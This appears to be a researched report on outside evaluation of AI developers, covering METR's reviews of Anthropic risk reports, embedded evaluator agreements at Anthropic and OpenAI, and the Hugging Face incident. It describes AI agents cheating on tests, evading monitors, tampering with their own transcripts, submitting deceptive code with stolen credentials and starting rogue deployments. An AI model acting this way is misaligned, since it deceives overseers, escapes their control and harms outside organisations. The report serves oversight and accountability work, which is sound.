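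METR asked Anthropic to make the answers visible to its employees, who might notice a false one. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a large company, but the approach is a sensible one to build on.

The checklist still led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. An evaluator who sees no mention of cheating in the chain of thought cannot tell whether the model has stopped cheating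 or only stopped writing about it.

METR's strongest disagreement with Anthropic was on the same subject. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would leave signs of its motives because it would need to reason in writing to plan any effective concealment. METR thought that simple misaligned reasoning, such as recognising a test, could be almost instinctive and need no writing. METR was slightly less confident as a result but still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

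METR also reviewed the redactions and found them small and justified. It considered whether Anthropic had described them accurately and given good reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. At METR's suggestion, the public report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, it had used to train Opus 4. METR could not verify the estimate.

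### Advice on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment

Five days before the pilot review, METR published a summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment and OpenAI's response, according to METR's list. OpenAI had accepted some of the outside recommendations on how it tried to make the model dangerous and declined others.

Unlike the reviews for Anthropic, this one took place while OpenAI could still change its procedure. The advice could therefore improve the evidence, whereas objections to a finished report more often change how the company describes its evidence.

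### Claude Opus 4.6 and evaluation awareness

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared with METR five passages redacted from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft review, and in March 2026 METR published reviews of both versions. METR agreed in the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible.

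METR's main objection concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal harmful goals. Anthropic argued that it had largely dealt with evaluation awareness by generating new scenarios for each run, but METR expected the model to recognise these as artificial too. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often that happened and whether the model then behaved differently. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

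METR's own tests contributed to this doubt. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. But Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour, so METR thought the assessment might have missed other kinds.

The correspondence also revealed problems that were not in Anthropic's report. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena sabotage tests had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried about uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training environments that rewarded power-seeking had failed on 4% of the environments. A basic human check of the unscanned environments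 largely reassured METR.

### The staff survey behind the automated research claim

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the creation of more dangerous systems so much that no one could make them safe in time. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

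METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its harness and tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every employee had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely". METR called this a significant issue, because an answer that covers everything from 0% to 50% cannot support a claim that the risk is very low.

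Five of the 16 employees did not give that answer at first. Three said such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

That was inaccurate, as METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic. One of the five had never directly answered the question Anthropic meant to ask. Anthropic thought this person was clearly answering a different question, but it had counted the missing answer as a "no". In terms of grounding theory, Anthropic had assumed a shared understanding of the question without establishing it.

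The follow-up could also have biased the result in one direction. Anthropic checked only the answers that implied high risk, although an employee who ticked "unlikely" could have misread the question just as easily. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five employees, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It rated this a minor issue.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic told them that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a risk level in its safety policy, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could judge such things accurately. Its own controlled trials had shown that developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their work, and some respondents may have spent little time with the new model.

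METR treated the small sample as a minor problem. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample of staff and had all clearly said no, up to about 17% of staff might still have said yes (since 0.83^16 is about 0.05). A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it would not make that opinion a better guide to what the model can do.

The argument also had a logical gap that no survey could fill. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but a model could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. METR's example was a model that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, because Anthropic had used automation of AI research as an early warning for the other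 kinds.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. A reader who saw only the verdict would therefore overestimate how much METR supported Anthropic's argument.

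This review also has two versions. The updated one drops the objection to the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. It also drops a complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the harness improvements. METR recommends the original, which reviews the report as Anthropic first published it. Publishing both is good practice because otherwise a developer could fix its mistakes just before publication and nobody outside would know that a reviewer had found them.

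### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report, published in August, covered February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and kept automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence. METR reviewed these two sections separately, with very different access for each.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and base it solely on the internal version of the report. From the report alone,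 reviewers can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but they have to trust Anthropic's description of its tests. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

The review of automated R&D, published in November, was part of an 11-week assessment of Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

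Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough for Anthropic to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Whether the company has crossed the threshold matters a good deal because by then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

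Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

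METR's objection seems right, because these measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models not yet released. Outsiders who tested only the public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

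In May, METR had objected to a staff survey that made the risk look low. In this review, it was also skeptical of staff polls that made the acceleration look dramatic. Anthropic employees had estimated in informal polls on Slack that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

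The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic's redactions in the 2025 pilot had been small. Better access gave METR a firmer basis for its judgment, but readers now have to take more of that judgment on trust.

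ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is stronger than the first because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk under review. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the redactions, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could at least check whether METR interpreted it reasonably.

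### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's reviews for Anthropic start from a case that Anthropic has written. For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR instead assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI itself, covering 16 February to 16 March. METR looked at whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

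For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve as a whole.

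METR combined this information with its own tests and organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also draws on incidents that companies had reported privately. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

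Reviewing a single model at release can miss a more capable one that staff may already be using internally, a weakness that a company-wide assessment avoids. But the companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the disclosures, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left after an unwelcome finding. METR also had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise, but METR itself judged what was important.

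METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of updates, which runs to 5 November, does not include a second report, but it also omits the first, so METR may have published a second without listing it. The August to October assessment of Anthropic is a separate project that covers only one company.

### What documents reveal and what tests reveal

The reviewers learned of the training pressure on the chain of thought, the miscounted survey answer and the more cautious private wording on acceleration from documents and correspondence. A tester could have spent months with the models without finding any of these, because they are facts about what Anthropic did and wrote. Reading is also the natural way to find gaps in a report's logic, such as the jump from "no full automation" to "very low risk".

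A reviewer who only reads a developer's documents is limited by what the developer knows. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, and it changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. A reviewer of the original documents would probably have missed the gap for the same reason Anthropic did, but someone who sent harmful requests to the live system might have found it.

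Tests can also contradict a plausible argument. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. In METR's preliminary tests, however, Opus 4.5 and other recent models sometimes evaded monitoring even with their written reasoning turned off, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to do the same. METR also noted that Anthropic's report did not directly measure the model's ability to reason without writing under full elicitation.

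Testing and document review can each make up for failures of the other. In May, METR needed test results before it could agree with Anthropic's conclusion, and it needed OpenAI's documents when GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating prevented it from reliably measuring the model's time horizon. But in both March and May, METR was also more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a major incident. Reviewers don't have this kind of evidence before a release, when a warning would be most useful, or for a model that the company uses only internally.

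### Whether criticism changed anything

The reviews changed the reports. An earlier version of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report led METR to drop 2 significant and 6 minor issues. These counts are a weak measure of safety, because a company can resolve an issue by adding a word to its report.

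Changes in practice are harder to establish. By the end of the pilot review, Anthropic had suggested steps to reduce training pressure on the chain of thought of future models, which METR found promising. Yet *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, shows that Anthropic still had to address the problem in its August 2026 report. METR had also criticised Anthropic's treatment of evaluation awareness in both 2025 and March 2026. In the August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than it believed. This disclosure is more candid, but it does not replace the measurements METR had asked for.

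In August, Anthropic also directly addressed the acceleration of research, which METR had said in May was missing from the argument. It may have done so because of the criticism or because the acceleration had become too large to ignore. McCandlish says the company began the work that led to the November assessment because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

There is no public evidence that any of these reviews delayed a release. The first three covered models already in public use, and the May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. By the time METR published its judgment of the July models, Anthropic had finished training two more, according to dates reported by The Indian Express.

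The November finding is a better test, because Anthropic has tied specific precautions to the threshold. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. McCandlish has promised a company report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

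## Evaluators working inside AI companies

A reviewer of a risk report mostly sees what the developer chose to write down and share. An embedded evaluator can also examine the company's systems, read internal documents, and ask engineers to explain them. AI companies began trying this in 2026, at first with one or two evaluators who stayed for three weeks.

### The three-week pilots

METR announced in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. OpenAI hosted a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to Reuters, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

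The visitors at both companies found several new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor internal agents.

These pilots are slightly better evidence that external evaluators add something than most of the joint tests of finished models, because the vulnerabilities were new. But they had no comparison group either. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the pilot, and the evaluators assessed the system only as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes, so there is no independent confirmation, as with CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent.

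OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so, though they expected more openness in future. The case for keeping the details private is good, since a published list of weaknesses in a working monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade it. The case for hiding the existence of a redaction is much weaker. If the summary said that OpenAI had removed a passage about, say, staffing, this would seldom help an attacker, and readers would know that something was missing.

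The escorts and company laptops address the companies' fear, reported by Reuters, that visiting evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But if escorts sit in on conversations, engineers may be less willing to criticise the company in front of a colleague.

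### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face incident

During the pilot, OpenAI also let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, investigate an accident. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test, after coordinating on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three reconstructed what the agents had done.

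On 29 July, the parties agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies would help.

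OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, including the raw chain of thought. It had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they included too many attackers to show what a typical agent on the message board did. The investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. On the last visit, it added a set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300.

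The investigators also had copies of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the internal model that played the main part in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

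On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. If they had written their report after two days, they might have described a shared plan rather than a coordinator giving out tasks.

To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 is small for this purpose. If they found the runs for 91 messages, for example, the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 96%.

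The records might also have been false. Some agents had researched how to tamper with their own transcripts, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had deliberately misrepresented. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out that a more successful attempt had erased its own traces. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but according to an OpenAI presentation, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it by the 19th. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, and this case supports that view.

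### AI agents that read the evidence

The investigators had six days on site, and many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for patterns and pick out passages for people to read. These agents often managed large groups of other agents. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also eventually raised their processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off classifiers that had interfered with the analysis of hacking material.

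The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR reports several errors in them:

- For an early version of a chart, an agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- Agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent.

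In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators didn't think either analysis agent had lied, but anyone relying on their summaries would have badly misjudged what happened.

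Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The investigators checked samples by hand, but this was difficult because single messages made little sense without context. They expect other errors remain.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created another problem because copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that their agents were covering for those copies, but were not confident they would have detected it. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

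Despite these faults, the method made it possible to investigate the incident in the time available. The count of messages is more reliable than the explanation of why hundreds of agents joined the attack, because it comes from a record that people could inspect in part and compare with the transcripts. The explanation depends much more on which passages the analysis agents selected and how they summarised them.

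OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled them as paraphrases. According to the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. This arrangement was better than the monitoring pilot's, although OpenAI and the same evaluators agreed to both in the same summer. Publication was also faster, coming ten days after the final visit.

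OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They disclosed that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the findings and still suspect that a team with no future access to protect would have used harsher language.

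### What METR asks companies for

METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the proposal covers the causes of an incident as well as the facts. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was of this narrower kind, and a full one has not yet followed.

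In October, METR proposed regular assessments of AI development inside companies. On its website, METR divides the work into alignment (including whether training might hide signs of worse misbehaviour), control (meaning whether internal agents could get away with serious harm), and how much AI is speeding up research.

The October proposal also covers the terms of access. Reuters reports that METR wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR thinks evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

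Private interviews matter because staff often know where to look for problems. An engineer speaking alone with an evaluator might mention a problem that the evaluator would not have thought to ask about.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement on 15 October, the day after METR's proposal. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

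METR's six-person embedded team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, though Clubic reports that it generally intends to share such details when they really matter, after internal approval. The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what it sees. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR's other researchers may criticise a weak argument in a risk report without knowing that a colleague has seen the missing evidence.

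METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, and METR may publicly dispute these as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more flexible.

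Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Most obviously, bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's Faculty and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others.

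SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* critiques how Anthropic judged a newer model's chemical and biological risk. Citing the pilot, it says an outside assessor should at least have all the non-public data behind the judgment, answers to follow-up questions, and a chance to draw public conclusions. It objects that Anthropic disclosed no such assessment for Mythos 5.1.

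A favourable review from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than the same review from a higher tier, because Anthropic could withhold approval if SecureBio concluded that the chapter badly understated the risk. Readers might then see only the reviews that Anthropic found acceptable. There is no sign that Anthropic has withheld approval, and it says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

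### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability tools. The announcements, quoted by thezvi, describe four rather different jobs.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Their work will be close to an audit in the strict sense. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

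METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like technical assistance than outside scrutiny.

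The table combines these announcements with the press reports on Anthropic's agreement.

| Arrangement | Scope | Length | Systems and data | Contact with staff | Redaction and veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No end date reported | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, with three exclusions | Staff may speak as to a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
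| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Not reported | Less than in the higher tiers | Not reported | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
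| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Not reported | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Not specified | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | OpenAI redacts confidential information; no public results on internal-only models |
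| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not reported | Internals of models in training | Embedded with OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Anthropic's agreement comes closer to METR's October proposal on access, since it covers the company's practices generally and includes most internal tools. But it excludes architecture, which could matter. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the design might trust the chain of thought too much.

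The two companies differ more on interviews. Anthropic's staff can talk to METR much as they talk to each other. Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, because a single employee may be mistaken. But OpenAI can also withhold data on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, so Apollo may be unable to confirm a true statement independently.

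OpenAI's disclosure terms have improved since the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not reveal redactions. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it could not assess. But redaction can still remove a great deal of evidence under either company's terms, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research showed.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

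On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the four assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal conversations on Slack.

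OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment was less extensive than METR had proposed, which supports part of the criticism. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that the company sets different terms for each assessor.

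Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the relevant safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and links them to its commitments under the White House accord.

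OpenAI is right that an evaluator can check many claims without reading every employee's messages. To find out whether the alignment tests cover deception, for example, an evaluator mostly needs the tests and the results. Internal messages also contain a lot of private and commercial material unrelated to safety.

But Altman promised employee-like access, and the lack of settled standards doesn't change what those words mean. An employee at OpenAI can usually ask a colleague a question without first checking a list. The restriction could also affect Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will see monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but it would probably never learn of an incident that the monitors missed and an engineer described only in a Slack message. The critics therefore have the better argument about the pledge, though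 the four projects may produce valuable results.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The limits on staff contact drew more attention because OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs around the start of October. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

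Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get it removed. All three thought the real reason was their safety work or advocacy.

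OpenAI denied this. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited a "breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, but did not describe the breach. METR declined to comment.

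The public evidence is too thin to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have had a serious reason that it could not discuss because of legal or privacy constraints. But its explanation is too vague for outsiders to check, and Korbak's and Balesni's accounts are specific enough to worry other employees who deal with evaluators.

In their letter, the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. They feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI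 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Their fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is true. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to share has a good reason to say as little as possible. Nobody has measured this effect, and an evaluator would find it hard to notice, because an engineer who keeps quiet about a problem gives the same answer as one who knows of none. Evaluators could at least record and publish how many people decline an interview.

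The approved list may help the employees named on it, because they know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, OpenAI will now hear about it before the conversation gets to anything important, so someone who wants to report a manager's mistake is unlikely to go to Apollo.

Balesni and Korbak had also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four assessors in November, but the two still regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

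### Results published and results promised

Most of the published results come from short visits. They include METR's March account of the Anthropic pilot, the October summary of the OpenAI pilot, and the Hugging Face report. SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report and METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research are also public, but METR began its assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team.

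SecureBio was still reviewing the August chapter in October. Apollo has promised two reports, one on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI has announced the projects with METR and Transluce, and Goodfire has said it will publish lessons as it works. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had each worked under the November agreements for no more than a few weeks when critics and supporters began arguing about them.

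## Accidents during tests run with outside partners

In most outside tests, the developer controls part of the setup and the evaluator controls the rest, so each can be wrong about the other's part. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests run by outside evaluators. The separate Hugging Face incident arose in OpenAI's own testing, but OpenAI's disclosure of it led Anthropic to search its records for similar cases.

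The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of information called the flag. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking, because the aim was to measure their full ability.

### What each side had to go on

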